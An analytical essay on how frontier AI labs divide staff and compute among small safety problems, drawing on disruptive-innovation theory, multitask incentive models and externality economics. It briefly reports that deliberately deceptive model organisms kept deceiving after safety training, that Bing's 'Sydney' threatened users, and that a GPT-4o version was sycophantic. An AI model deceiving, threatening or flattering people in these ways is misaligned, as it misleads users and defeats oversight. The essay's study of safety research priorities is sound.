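# How large AI developers resource small but important safety problems

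## What a niche safety problem is and how a lab divides its resources

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs researchers and engineers to keep its models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Some train models on human judgements of their answers, some try to understand a model's internal workings, and others test whether a model could help a user build a weapon. Managers have to divide limited staff and processors among many such safety problems. Some problems get large teams, and others get a handful of people or nobody. Observers disagree about whether the labs are neglecting the problems with few or no staff or setting priorities sensibly.

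### Three tests

A safety problem is niche if it meets three conditions. It needs few people or little money relative to the size of the lab. Ignoring it carries serious expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). And few people in the lab have a stake in it: no product group is waiting for the result, no big team has built its plans around it, and few managers would notice if the work stopped.

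A niche problem is different from an unpopular or unimportant one. Colleagues may dislike working on an unpopular problem or hearing about it, but it can still require a huge amount of work. For example, rebuilding a lab's security so that a foreign intelligence service could not steal its models might irritate the lab's engineers and also need hundreds of them. An unimportant problem would do little harm, so a lab is right to ignore it.

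A problem that is small only because nobody has started on it is harder to recognise. Three people may work on it today because it needs three, or because the lab has only ever hired three. Headcount is the same either way, so one has to ask what a competent team would do with thirty. The answer also affects how much the first hires are worth. Cotton-Barratt, in essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to prioritise research, suggests that returns may be higher at the start of a field than later. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of first-rate contributors. In new fields, their number grew with the square root of all contributors, so four times as many people meant twice as many first-rate ones. In mature fields, it grew only with the logarithm, which rises more slowly. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well such a count measures progress.

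### Three examples

Multi-agent safety is the study of risks that arise when several AI systems interact. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the simple example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms interacted in ways that were hard to predict and the stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars. Academic researchers have techniques for making artificial agents cooperate more reliably, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), nobody has yet carried them over to frontier systems.

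Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful in order to study those tendencies. The name comes from biology, where mice stand in for humans. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after researchers applied safety techniques to them.

AI welfare concerns whether AI systems have, or could come to have, experiences or interests that people can harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including this one. They left AI welfare out of their main chart because none of the ten areas of harm in their scoring guide directly covered harm to an AI system. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgement of the risk's importance.

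Of these examples, model organisms fit the definition best, since they are simpler than the most advanced models and a small group can do useful work on them. Multi-agent safety may turn out to be a large problem that is still new. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $10 million, jointly with Schmidt Sciences and other funders, and describes the field as new and too big for any single lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a notice of the same call, predicts that market forces will deal with some of the problems and that others will "fall through the gaps". The problems that market forces miss are more likely to be niche. AI welfare needs few people at present, but its place on the list is provisional because nobody can say with confidence how much harm ignoring it would cause.

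### Staff, compute, model access and management attention

A team working on any of these problems needs four resources. The first is staff, including the few specialists who know the subject. Compute is the processor time used to train, test and run models. Model access is permission to use models that the public cannot, such as unreleased versions, and sometimes to retrain them or examine their internal workings. Management attention is the time senior people spend reviewing the work, making decisions about it and defending it.

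A surplus of one resource seldom makes up for a lack of another. Eight researchers without compute can do theory. If they have plenty of compute but no access to the lab's newest model, they may study the wrong system. How much access matters depends on the problem. Delaney and colleagues point out that work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, does not require the largest models. Researchers do need access to a lab's newest agents to study how those agents behave in groups. Attention is awkward to allocate because a small problem needs almost as much of it as a large one. A director may need as long to review a plan for eight people as a plan for eighty.

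Resources usually reach a team through a periodic budget. In a report on one safety team, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) wrote that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and let researchers request extra "flex" capacity in between, which executives could refuse. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that compute allocation is one of the moments that force the company to ask whether its compute and people are going to the highest priorities. He said leaders give large blocks of compute to a few bets, "say three to five" from each research organisation, and managers also receive flexible pools to spend on things they believe in.

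Chen was talking about research in general, not safety in particular, and other labs may work differently. Still, a niche problem that needs eight people will rarely be among an organisation's three to five bets, so it has to depend on a manager's flexible pool and could lose that support if the manager leaves or loses interest. However, Chen also said that projects no leader was steering have become core parts of the research plan after a researcher brought strong evidence for them.

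In most large companies, a team lead also needs an approved opening before recruiting anyone, and a large compute budget is little use to a team with nobody to run the experiments. A senior person decides contested requests for staff or compute. A team too small to make its own case therefore depends more on an internal sponsor, someone senior who argues for its budget and can get it approved.

### When resources are well divided

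A lab has divided its resources well when the last unit it spends on each problem reduces expected harm by the same amount. If moving one researcher from a large team to a small one would lower total expected harm, the lab should do so, and keep moving people until the gain disappears. The same condition applies to any fixed budget. *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, for example, states that progress is fastest when all investments in it have equal marginal returns.

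Turning the condition into headcounts requires an assumption about how quickly returns fall. A common one is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of staff brings the same improvement. Cotton-Barratt derives this for a field with many different problems. He assumes that their difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. About as many problems then take 100 to 1,000 days of work as take 10 to 100. Solving the harder group takes ten times as much work for about the same benefit. His real-world example is new drugs in the United States, where approvals rose roughly in a straight line while the resources used to develop them grew exponentially.

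Take an invented lab with 400 safety staff. Each problem carries a share *w* of the lab's weighted risk, which is likelihood times severity, and has *n* people working on it. With logarithmic returns those people reduce expected harm in proportion to *w* × ln *n*, and one more person is worth about *w*/*n*. That value is equal across all problems only when every problem's staff is proportional to its share of the risk:

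*n* = *w* × 400

A problem with 2% of the weighted risk should get 8 people, and a problem with 30% should get 120. The last person on each adds the same value, since 0.02/8 and 0.30/120 both equal 0.0025.

Others reach the same rule for different reasons. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, for the advice to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Cotton-Barratt conjectures that resources should be proportional to benefits when people know how much each solution is worth but not how hard it is to find.

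The rule treats every risk as equally easy to reduce, and it needs somebody to supply the weights, which is hard. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even with pragmatic mitigations in place. A lab that took those numbers at face value could dismiss almost none of the risks, and several of the experts did not trust the number for AI welfare.

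### Minimum team size

The logarithmic curve cannot hold down to the first hire, because a lone researcher who has to build the tools, run the experiments and check the results may finish none of it. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, analyse this situation with an S-shaped curve, on which small investments achieve little, medium ones achieve a lot, and returns then diminish. If the total budget is small enough, the best plan is to put all of it into one project. In their numerical example with two identical projects, one of them should get nothing if the budget is below 1. Between 1 and 1.225, both should get something, but in unequal amounts, and an equal split is best only above 1.225.

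The minimum size for a research team is less clear. *The relationship between quality and quantity in research* (Europhysics News, 2010) summarises a model with two group-size thresholds, which differ by discipline. Groups below the lower threshold are vulnerable. Above it, quality rises strongly with size up to the upper threshold, which is about twice the lower one, and extra people beyond that hardly improve it. A post in the NZ Herald objected that the pattern may be an artefact of the official assessments that supplied the quality scores. Some minimum seems likely on general grounds, but neither source gives a figure for AI safety teams.

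Suppose a team at the invented lab needs at least five people to produce anything. Under the proportional rule, the problem with 2% of the risk gets 8 people, which is enough. A problem with 1% would get 4, so a manager who closes any team smaller than five will leave it with no staff. Ten such problems would together make up 10% of the weighted risk and have no one working on them, even though the manager applied the same rules to every problem.

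A lab should assign nobody to some problems, and the same arithmetic can identify them. Suppose the work is scored as before, with any team below five counting as zero. Five people on the 1% problem achieve 0.01 × ln 5, or about 0.016. Moving them there leaves 395 of the 400 people on the other problems, which lowers the score for those problems by 0.99 × ln(400/395), or about 0.012. The lab should therefore staff the team, even though five people is more than the problem's proportional share. If a problem's share of the risk is below roughly 0.8%, the loss exceeds the gain and the lab should assign nobody to it. The cut-off depends on the invented numbers. An outsider can conclude little from the absence of a team without some estimate of the risk and of the minimum workable team size.

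### A small share and a small amount

Eight people out of 400 is both a small number and a small share, but the two can change independently. If the lab grows to 4,000 safety staff and the team stays at eight, its share falls from 2% to 0.2% while it does the same work as before. The logarithmic formula would now assign it 80 people, but the formula sets no upper limit, and a niche problem by definition needs few people. If eight were enough at the start and the problem has not grown, the falling share doesn't mean the lab is neglecting it.

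A lab with 50 safety staff that assigns 2% of them to the same problem has one person on it, which is below the workable minimum. Even at 10%, it would have only five, fewer than the larger lab has at 2%. Research results depend on the absolute amount of resources, but management attention probably depends more on the share, because a director compares each item with everything else on the agenda.

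### Four views

There are four main views on why some safety problems have so few people working on them and whether that is a mistake. One is that large organisations pass over small problems because the amounts involved are too small to interest their leaders. Another is that labs fund the safety work that helps their business. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found a similar pattern among developers of AI agent products, who acted on risks when those risks threatened business success. Some critics emphasise internal power, and expect a problem without a sponsor to lose out regardless of its merits. The opposing view is that the present allocation is good enough, because a small team at a large lab may already have all the people and compute it can use.

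## The view that large organisations pass over small problems

The best-known argument that large organisations neglect small opportunities comes from business research. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997), a professor at Harvard Business School, asked why well-run companies keep losing markets to much smaller rivals. He looked most closely at makers of computer disk drives. Six new types of drive had changed that industry, and the dominant firm had kept its lead only twice. Christensen attributed these losses to reasonable habits rather than to lazy or foolish managers. The companies listened to their best customers and invested where returns looked highest, which steered them away from markets that were still small.

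Christensen used the term "disruptive technologies" for the products that caught established firms off guard. They were worse than existing products on the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or simpler, and a few customers outside the main market wanted them. Christensen was writing about revenue, not safety. If his argument applies to frontier labs, it would explain why some safety problems have almost no staff even when everyone at the lab is competent and means well.

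### Growth arithmetic and size matching

Suppose investors expect a company to grow by 20% a year. If it has $40 million in revenue, it must find another $8 million next year. If it has $4 billion, it must find $800 million, and according to Christensen no new market is that large. A new market worth $8 million would meet the small company's whole target but only 1% of the large company's. For a company with revenue *R* and a target growth rate *g*, a new market worth *m* supplies this fraction of the growth it needs:

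*m* / (*g* × *R*)

A market of a given size can supply a smaller fraction of a company's growth as the company gets larger. Managers have good reasons to care about growth. When investors lower their growth forecasts, the company's share price usually falls and employees' stock options lose value. Promising staff also leave when growth slows, because fewer senior posts open up.

Apple sold 43,000 Apple II computers in that model's first two years, and the success allowed it to go public. In 1993 and 1994 it sold 140,000 Newtons, an early handheld computer, and most observers considered the product a flop. A company of Apple's earlier size would have celebrated those sales, but the Newton's first-year sales came to about 1% of Apple's revenue. The Newton was also expensive to develop and bad at recognising handwriting, so Apple's size was not the only reason it was considered a flop.

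Many large companies wait until a new market is big enough to interest them. Christensen found that this often fails because the early entrants have by then learned to serve the market in ways that latecomers struggle to copy. He advised giving a small opportunity to an organisation small enough to care about it. Control Data, which made drives for mainframe computers in Minneapolis, sent a group to Oklahoma City to sell a smaller drive. One manager said the company needed people who could "get excited about a $50,000 order", because in Minneapolis orders under a million dollars got no attention. The Oklahoma City group made a profit and at times held a fifth of the market for the higher-capacity versions of that drive.

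Christensen also claimed that nobody can analyse a market that does not yet exist. *Disk/Trend Report*, the industry's main source of data, forecast how many drives of each new type manufacturers would ship in the first four years. For two types sold to existing customers, the forecasts were within 8% of the true figure. Three forecasts for types that opened new markets were off by 35%, 265% and 550%. A company that insists on a reliable estimate before it spends money will therefore reject many new markets or rely on invented numbers. This problem has nothing to do with a market's size, since a company can understand a small market well and be unable to forecast a potentially huge one.

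### How a proposal reaches senior managers

Growth targets explain what senior managers want, but most proposals never reach them. Christensen took his account of the earlier stages from Joseph Bower, whose *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970) described how large companies decide what to fund. First, an engineer or marketer low in the firm has an idea and works out what the project would involve. Middle managers cannot back every idea, so they choose a few and write them up in the form most likely to win approval. Senior managers then choose among the remaining proposals. They may believe they are allocating the company's resources, but their subordinates have already made many of the important decisions.

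Even after approval, several projects may need the same engineers or equipment, and middle managers decide which project gets them first. When Control Data was developing an earlier small disk drive in Minneapolis, it kept pulling engineers off the project to fix problems with products for its main customers.

A middle manager has personal reasons to avoid small, uncertain projects, since backing a big success helps a career and backing a failure can end it. Christensen noted that companies often forgive a project that fails because the technology did not work, since everyone expects research to be unpredictable. They are less forgiving when a finished product has no buyers, because by then they have paid for the factory and the marketing, and everyone can see the failure. He imagined a manager who hears two pitches and backs the first. In that pitch, a marketer proposes a faster drive for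 workstation makers, who spend $600 million a year on drives and have already asked for prototypes. In the second, an engineer proposes a smaller, cheaper drive and thinks there must be a market for it somewhere.

Size and uncertainty both count against the engineer's proposal. Even if the small drive sells, it will add little to the company's revenue. But a small project with a customer already waiting might get through, so the process Bower describes works more strongly against uncertain projects than against small ones.

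A small project may fail even with the chief executive's support. In 1994 the chief executive of a large drive maker showed Christensen the fourth generation of a 1.8-inch drive that his company had developed but never sold. He insisted there was no market. *Disk/Trend Report* had measured that market at $40 million the year before, and one of Christensen's students, who had worked at Honda, said Honda was buying such drives from a start-up for its car navigation systems. Christensen concluded that the chief executive had ordered the product but had given his staff no reason to sell it. The salespeople had quotas to meet and their contacts were in the computer industry, so they gained little from a small order by a carmaker.

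### Kittyhawk and Plus Development

Hewlett-Packard's Kittyhawk project shows how a large company can spoil a small opportunity while giving it plenty of support. In 1991 the company had revenue of about $20 billion, including about $600 million from its disk drive division. Employees in the division proposed a 1.3-inch drive, much smaller than any it had made before. Executives required the project to reach $150 million in annual revenue within three years.

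The team therefore looked for a market that could grow that fast and chose handheld computers. A market research firm agreed. The engineers built what makers of those computers wanted, including a sensor that let the drive survive a three-foot fall onto concrete, and the division planned to charge $250. Handheld computers then sold far worse than expected. Most orders came from makers of products the team had not considered, such as Japanese-language word processors and small cash registers. Video game companies eventually asked for very large numbers of a simpler drive at about $50, but the division had already spent its money on costly features and factory capacity. It withdrew Kittyhawk in late 1994.

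This project was not neglected. It had a heavyweight team and a lot of senior support, according to the case summary in Stanford University's *EE204*, a business course for engineers. *small wonder*, on Hewlett-Packard's own history site, offers a simpler explanation, that the drive was too far ahead of its market. Christensen's account helps explain why the company could not wait for the market to catch up. The early sales might have satisfied a start-up, but they were far below what the division needed. A safety team could face the same difficulty if its lab funded it on condition that it quickly produced a result for the flagship model. The team might then choose a problem that suited the deadline over the one that mattered most.

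Quantum, a maker of drives for mid-sized computers, instead pursued its small opportunity through a separate company. According to Christensen, several employees decided in 1984 to leave and build a thin drive that owners of personal computers could plug into their machines. Quantum's executives financed the new company, Plus Development, and kept 80% of it. Plus had its own building, managers and staff. By 1987 sales of Quantum's older drives had largely disappeared, so Quantum bought the remaining 20% and gave Plus's executives its most senior jobs. By 1994 Quantum sold more drives than any other company in the world.

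Wikipedia's *Plus Development*, however, dates the company to October 1983 and traces it to a dinner conversation involving Quantum's president, which suggests that the idea had support at the top from the start. Plus's sales also remained modest. According to StorageNewsletter's 1991 trade report *Plus Development to Merge With Quantum Distribution*, Plus had about 150 employees and contributed about 10% of Quantum's annual revenue of $878 million. Another StorageNewsletter history credits Plus with technology that helped Quantum enter the 3.5-inch drive market sooner. Quantum seems to have gained more from Plus's technology and managers than from its sales, so a parent company that looked only at revenue would have undervalued it.

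### Criticism of Christensen's evidence

The historian Jill Lepore complained in the *New Yorker* in 2014, as quoted by e-Literate, that Christensen's book consists of "handpicked case studies". His count of disk drive companies is less open to this objection because it covers all 83 firms that entered the American industry between 1976 and 1993. Of those that entered markets less than two years old, 37% reached $100 million in annual sales at least once, compared with 6% of those that entered established markets. But it made little difference whether the entrant was a start-up or a company that already made other products. The count leaves out companies that considered entering and decided against it, so it cannot show whether large firms were more likely to stay away.

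King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, ran the broadest test. They took 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and a later book that Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor, and they surveyed and interviewed 79 experts on the industries involved. To avoid influencing the answers, they did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation. They then checked each case against four elements of the theory:

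| Element | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms were able to respond to the new technology | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result of it | 48 |

Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four requirements. The requirement that improvements exceed customers' needs alone ruled out 60 cases. Size matching doesn't depend on that requirement, and King and Baatartogtokh did not test the growth arithmetic. Their result therefore weakens the general theory of disruption much more than it weakens the claim that large companies overlook small markets.

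Some of their other findings do count against that claim. In 30 cases the experts thought the established firms could not have responded, because they lacked the skills or because regulation prevented it. Those firms may have wanted the new market badly. In at least 30% of the cases, so many newcomers rushed in that one of them was likely to find the best business model even if the established firms tried just as hard. So even if small firms won most of the new markets, it does not follow that large firms ignored those markets. Outsiders could likewise produce most of the research on a safety problem because there are more of them, even if the labs were doing their share.

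Christensen's prediction about 1.8-inch drives also failed. In 1995 he and Bower warned that companies that stayed with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch drives. An executive at one drive maker publicly disagreed, and King and Baatartogtokh point out that he was right, because nobody makes 1.8-inch drives any more. Large companies that passed over that small market lost little in the long run.

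Christensen's defenders questioned the test. Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman published separate responses in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, in the same journal. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements, that more than 40 earlier articles had examined it, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. His last point is fair. King and Baatartogtokh sided with the theory when experts on the same case disagreed, but that rule could help it only in cases with more than one expert, and most had about one. More interviews might therefore have raised the theory's score. A 2015 Digitopoly blog commentary, *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, called King and Baatartogtokh's reading of the theory "very literal".

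Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, argued that people had widely misunderstood and misapplied the theory's core ideas. That is a weak answer to King and Baatartogtokh, because they used the examples that Christensen and Raynor had picked. King and Baatartogtokh wanted to keep the theory as a warning about shortsighted management but stop using it to make predictions. Both sides could accept that some large companies pass over small markets that later matter, but how often this happens is still unknown.

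### Applying the argument to safety

To apply the argument to a frontier lab, one has to accept something like the following premises:

1. Leaders of a large lab judge safety projects by a kind of output that must grow as the lab grows.
2. A niche safety problem yields little of that output.
3. Middle managers decide which safety proposals leaders see, and they gain little by backing small ones.
4. Nobody can estimate the benefit of work on a new problem well enough to satisfy a lab that asks for numbers.
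5. A large lab cannot manage many small projects at once.

If all five are true, a large lab will give niche problems few people or none.

The analogy is weakest where it needs an equivalent of revenue. Safety work reduces risk, and no investor expects a lab to reduce 20% more risk every year. A problem that accounts for 2% of a lab's weighted risk still accounts for 2% if the lab grows from 400 safety staff to 4,000 and its risks stay in proportion. The $8 million market, by contrast, falls from the entire growth target to 1% of it as the company grows. If leaders ranked safety projects by expected harm, the size of the lab would not affect the ranking.

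Leaders cannot observe harm that did not happen, so they may judge a safety team by what they can see, such as papers, fixes that went into the latest model, or tests that a product needed before launch. As the lab releases more products and publishes more research, a team of eight accounts for a smaller share of that output. Whether the growth arithmetic applies to safety therefore depends on what leaders measure, and neither Christensen nor his critics studied AI labs. King and Baatartogtokh did question whether a theory that assumes companies maximise shareholder value fits the non-profit organisations and regulated utilities that made up about 9% of their cases. An expert on community colleges told them that the colleges' mission of broad access often conflicts with cutting costs. A lab with a safety mission might keep a small team going for similar reasons, although most labs also have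 investors to satisfy.

Even in an ordinary business, the measure used to allocate resources can affect which projects get them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* claims that in large companies, projects aimed at large, obvious markets "invariably get priority". Christensen's account of Intel contradicts this. In the 1970s, Intel's main business was memory chips. It divided factory capacity among its product lines in proportion to their gross margins. As competition cut the margins on memory, this formula shifted capacity to microprocessors, a newer product whose market nobody understood, while senior managers were still concentrating on memory. An AI lab that moved staff to wherever one more person would reduce risk the most could similarly move them to niche problems, if somebody could estimate those reductions.

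Work on a niche safety problem yields few papers or product fixes, but it reduces risk substantially. Christensen's new markets were small because they brought in little money at first, whereas a niche safety problem is small only in the staff it needs. A leader who treats the two as small in the same sense confuses the amount of work required with the benefit of doing it.

Bower's account of middle managers probably fits labs in part. A manager who decides which requests for staff and compute go up to the leadership can expect more credit for a large programme than for a small one. But the risk to a manager's career is lower than in Christensen's companies, because most failed safety projects fail when an experiment does not work, and companies tend to forgive that kind of failure. The equivalent of a product without buyers would be a team set up to study a danger that never appears, and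 it could take years to be sure of that. Some projects also succeed without a leader's backing at first, as Mark Chen said of research at OpenAI.

The benefit of working on a risk is at least as hard to estimate as the benefit of entering a market, as the experts' doubts about the AI welfare ratings show. A company that ignores a good market eventually sees a rival making money there, but a lab that ignores a risk may learn of its mistake only from an accident. Researchers can sometimes get evidence earlier and cheaply, for example from model organisms. Christensen similarly advised companies considering new markets to assume their forecasts are wrong and spend a little to learn before committing much. But a small lab cannot forecast an unfamiliar risk any better than a large one. Uncertainty can therefore explain why a problem has no staff at a lab of any size, but it would make large labs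 do worse only if they also demanded numerical estimates more than small labs do.

There is good evidence that a large organisation can run many small projects. When Christensen was writing, Johnson & Johnson had more than $20 billion in revenue and consisted of 160 companies that ran themselves, some with sales below $20 million. It launched disruptive products through very small companies that it had bought for the purpose. Running a small project without a separate unit is much harder. Stuart Mabon, founder and chief executive of the disk drive maker Micropolis, moved his company to a new type of drive without one. He said it took "100 percent of my time and energy for eighteen months" to keep staff and money from going back to the old product.

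The invented lab with 400 safety staff could have five teams of 80 or 50 teams of eight. If its safety director spent one day a quarter reviewing each team, reviews would take up five of roughly 65 working days with the large teams and 50 with the small ones. A director who insists on approving everything will prefer the large teams. One who lets team leads make most of their own decisions could manage 50 teams, but would know less about what each is doing. A large lab can therefore run many small projects, but only if its leaders give up some control. Later research on autonomous units bears on whether that trade is worth making.

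### What the view predicts

If this view is right, larger labs should neglect small problems more, whoever leads them. Suppose managers overlook any project that would use less than 2% of the safety staff. The cut-off would be eight people in a lab with 400 safety staff and 80 in a lab with 4,000. A problem that needs eight people would qualify at the smaller lab but not at the larger one, even though it is equally dangerous at both and the larger lab could spare the staff more easily.

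If this view is right, a lab's smallest safety teams would close, merge into larger programmes or never start as the lab grows. A fall in these teams' share of staff would not be enough to show this. Small labs would be more willing to take on small problems, unless they were too small to spare a workable team. Neglect would therefore be worst in the largest labs and in the smallest, which lack the staff.

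If large organisations pass over small problems because of their size, a new chief executive should make little lasting difference. Mabon's success at Micropolis is an exception that Christensen considered rare and costly. If small safety teams regularly appeared and disappeared with particular leaders, internal power would explain this better than size. Size would also be a poor explanation if a large lab kept small teams working on problems that affect its products but closed equally small teams working on problems that do not.

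## The view that labs fund the safety work that pays

Some critics think that whether a large lab funds work on a safety problem depends more on how the problem affects its products than on the problem's size. They expect a lab to fund work on even a tiny problem if solving it wins customers or satisfies regulators, and to neglect a huge one if solving it earns nothing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic named Dai, who complained in 2025 that financial incentives often turn alignment work (roughly, work on making models behave as intended) into "product development in disguise".

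Labs can favor safety work that pays even if their managers are not cynical. Companies in every industry tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who cannot make them pay for it. Economists call such harm a negative externality.

### The share of the benefit that a lab captures

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could hurt the driver, who may then buy a different make next time. It could also hurt pedestrians, but they are not the manufacturer's customers, so it has less reason to protect them unless the law makes it pay for their injuries.

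Suppose a lab spends *x* dollars a year on a safety problem and thereby prevents *B*(*x*) dollars of harm. The lab itself receives a share *s* of that benefit, through higher sales or lower legal costs, for example. If it cares only about profit, it keeps spending until the last dollar earns back exactly one dollar:

*s* × *B*′(*x*) = 1

Here *B*′(*x*) is the harm that the last dollar prevents. To serve society as a whole, the lab should keep spending until *B*′(*x*) = 1. With logarithmic returns, *B*(*x*) = *V* × ln *x*, so the last dollar prevents *V*/*x* dollars of harm. The best amount for society is then *V*, and the lab spends *s* × *V*.

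In an invented example, a lab faces two problems, each with a *V* of $100 million. The first is wrong answers to paying customers, and the lab captures 50% of the benefit of reducing them. The second harms people who never use the lab's products, and the lab captures 2%. The lab will spend $50 million on the first and $2 million on the second. The last dollar prevents $2 of harm on the first and $50 on the second. Moving a dollar from the first to the second would prevent another $48 of harm, but the lab would gain nothing, because the last dollar spent on each problem earns it one dollar.

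If the second problem were ten times as large, the lab would spend $20 million on it, still less than half of what it spends on the first. If the second problem were a tenth as large, the lab would spend $200,000. That might not pay for one researcher, let alone the smallest team that could do the work, so the lab would probably spend nothing. It would still spend $5 million on an equally small problem with a captured share of 50%.

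If a lab captured 2% of the benefit of its work on every safety problem, it would spend too little on all of them but divide its budget among them in the right proportions. To explain why a lab neglects one problem in particular, critics have to show that it captures a smaller share of the benefit there than elsewhere.

Shares as low as 2% are plausible. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. His estimate was about 2.2%, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The share varies between industries. A drug company with a strong patent may keep much of the benefit, while nobody can own a better method of forecasting the weather. Nordhaus measured an average for innovation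 in general, so his figure is weak evidence about any particular safety problem, but it does show that companies can keep innovating while most of the benefit goes to others.

A lab may capture a smaller share of the benefits from work on some safety problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Customers also have to recognise a safer model before they will pay more for it, and Askell and colleagues expected most customers to have little information about the risks. Rivals can use a lab's findings too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that companies may do too little exploratory safety research because of such spillovers and fixed upfront costs. Refining a method that already works in a lab's own products is a safer investment than exploratory research.

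A lab can still profit from preventing harm to its customers' businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes damage the agencies' reputations, so they will pay more for a safer model. If they pay by subscription and the provider has half the bargaining power, it receives half of what they gain, which makes *s* 50%. The provider may still do too little safety work, because each agency negotiates its own fee, even though the agencies as a group would pay for more. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks, for which a lab is least likely to find a customer who will pay.

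### Researchers who divide their time between two tasks

The captured share explains what executives would fund, but researchers also decide how to use their own time, and the way a lab judges them affects that choice. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. It opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

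In the two-task version of the model, an employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. Pay consists of a fixed salary plus a reward *a* for each unit of effort on the measured task. Both tasks draw on the same time and energy, so a higher reward for the first makes the employee do less of the second. Let *d* be the effort lost from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If the employer can measure the first task without error, the best reward is

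*a* = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. Suppose an extra hour on a product launch is worth $200 to a lab, an extra hour on an unmeasured safety problem is worth $300, and each extra hour on the launch takes half an hour from the safety problem. The best reward is 200 − 0.5 × 300, or $50 an hour. A manager who thought only about the launch would offer $200. If the safety work were worth more than $400 an hour, any reward for the launch would make the lab worse off.

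Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered workers who will do some work without a bonus and do not mind how they split their time between tasks. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot easily measure attention to detail. If the owner rewards punctuality, even slightly, the builder puts all their effort into finishing on time. The owner does better to pay a fixed price, provided the job is worthless without some attention to detail.

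Many researchers would work on a safety problem because it interests them, but one whose promotion depends on product launches still has a reason to put off tests that no product team has requested. The measure a lab chooses may help some niche problems and hurt others. Judging researchers on benchmarks, which are standard tests of models, favours problems that already have one, while judging them on papers favours work that produces a clear result quickly. Research on model organisms could do well when judged on papers, since each experiment is self-contained.

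OpenAI has said that before it launched a version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic (too eager to please its users), its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. This is only partly an example of the multitask problem, because OpenAI did not describe anyone shifting effort to earn a reward. But it shows that a lab with no measure of a problem can miss it even in its main product, where the lab's captured share ought to be high.

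Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A lab could do this by giving a dedicated safety team ordinary salaries and no launch targets. The team's researchers would then have no reason to shift towards product work, but its budget would still depend on executives who may themselves be judged on launches.

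### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

In their analysis of 80 papers, Delaney and colleagues considered how safety research can benefit a lab. A good reputation attracts customers and staff, and a bad incident can damage it, as happened to Microsoft when its Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Research can also help a lab comply with current or future regulation. For instance, governments that want companies to explain important automated decisions give labs a reason to study how their models make them.

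The third return is a more useful model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to prefer refinements of this method to more speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Both are ways of improving human feedback, but the refinements produce useful results sooner.

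For multi-agent safety, usefulness is the strongest of the three incentives. Customers whose AI agents deal with other companies' agents will want those dealings to go well. Reputation and regulation are weaker incentives because it may be unclear whom to blame after an accident involving several developers' systems. Labs might also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that the spread of agents would make the subject more relevant to labs but that some of these barriers would remain. Google DeepMind's later decision to join other funders in paying outside researchers is consistent with that prediction.

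The incentives for model organisms look worse. News that a lab has deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public. The results could encourage new regulation, and if an accident followed, a lab that had known of the danger might find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim. The work also teaches the lab little about improving its products, since the models are simpler than its best ones. In the formula, *s* could even be negative, and a lab that cared only about profit would then spend nothing, however much harm the research prevented. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work, which is hard to explain by profit alone.

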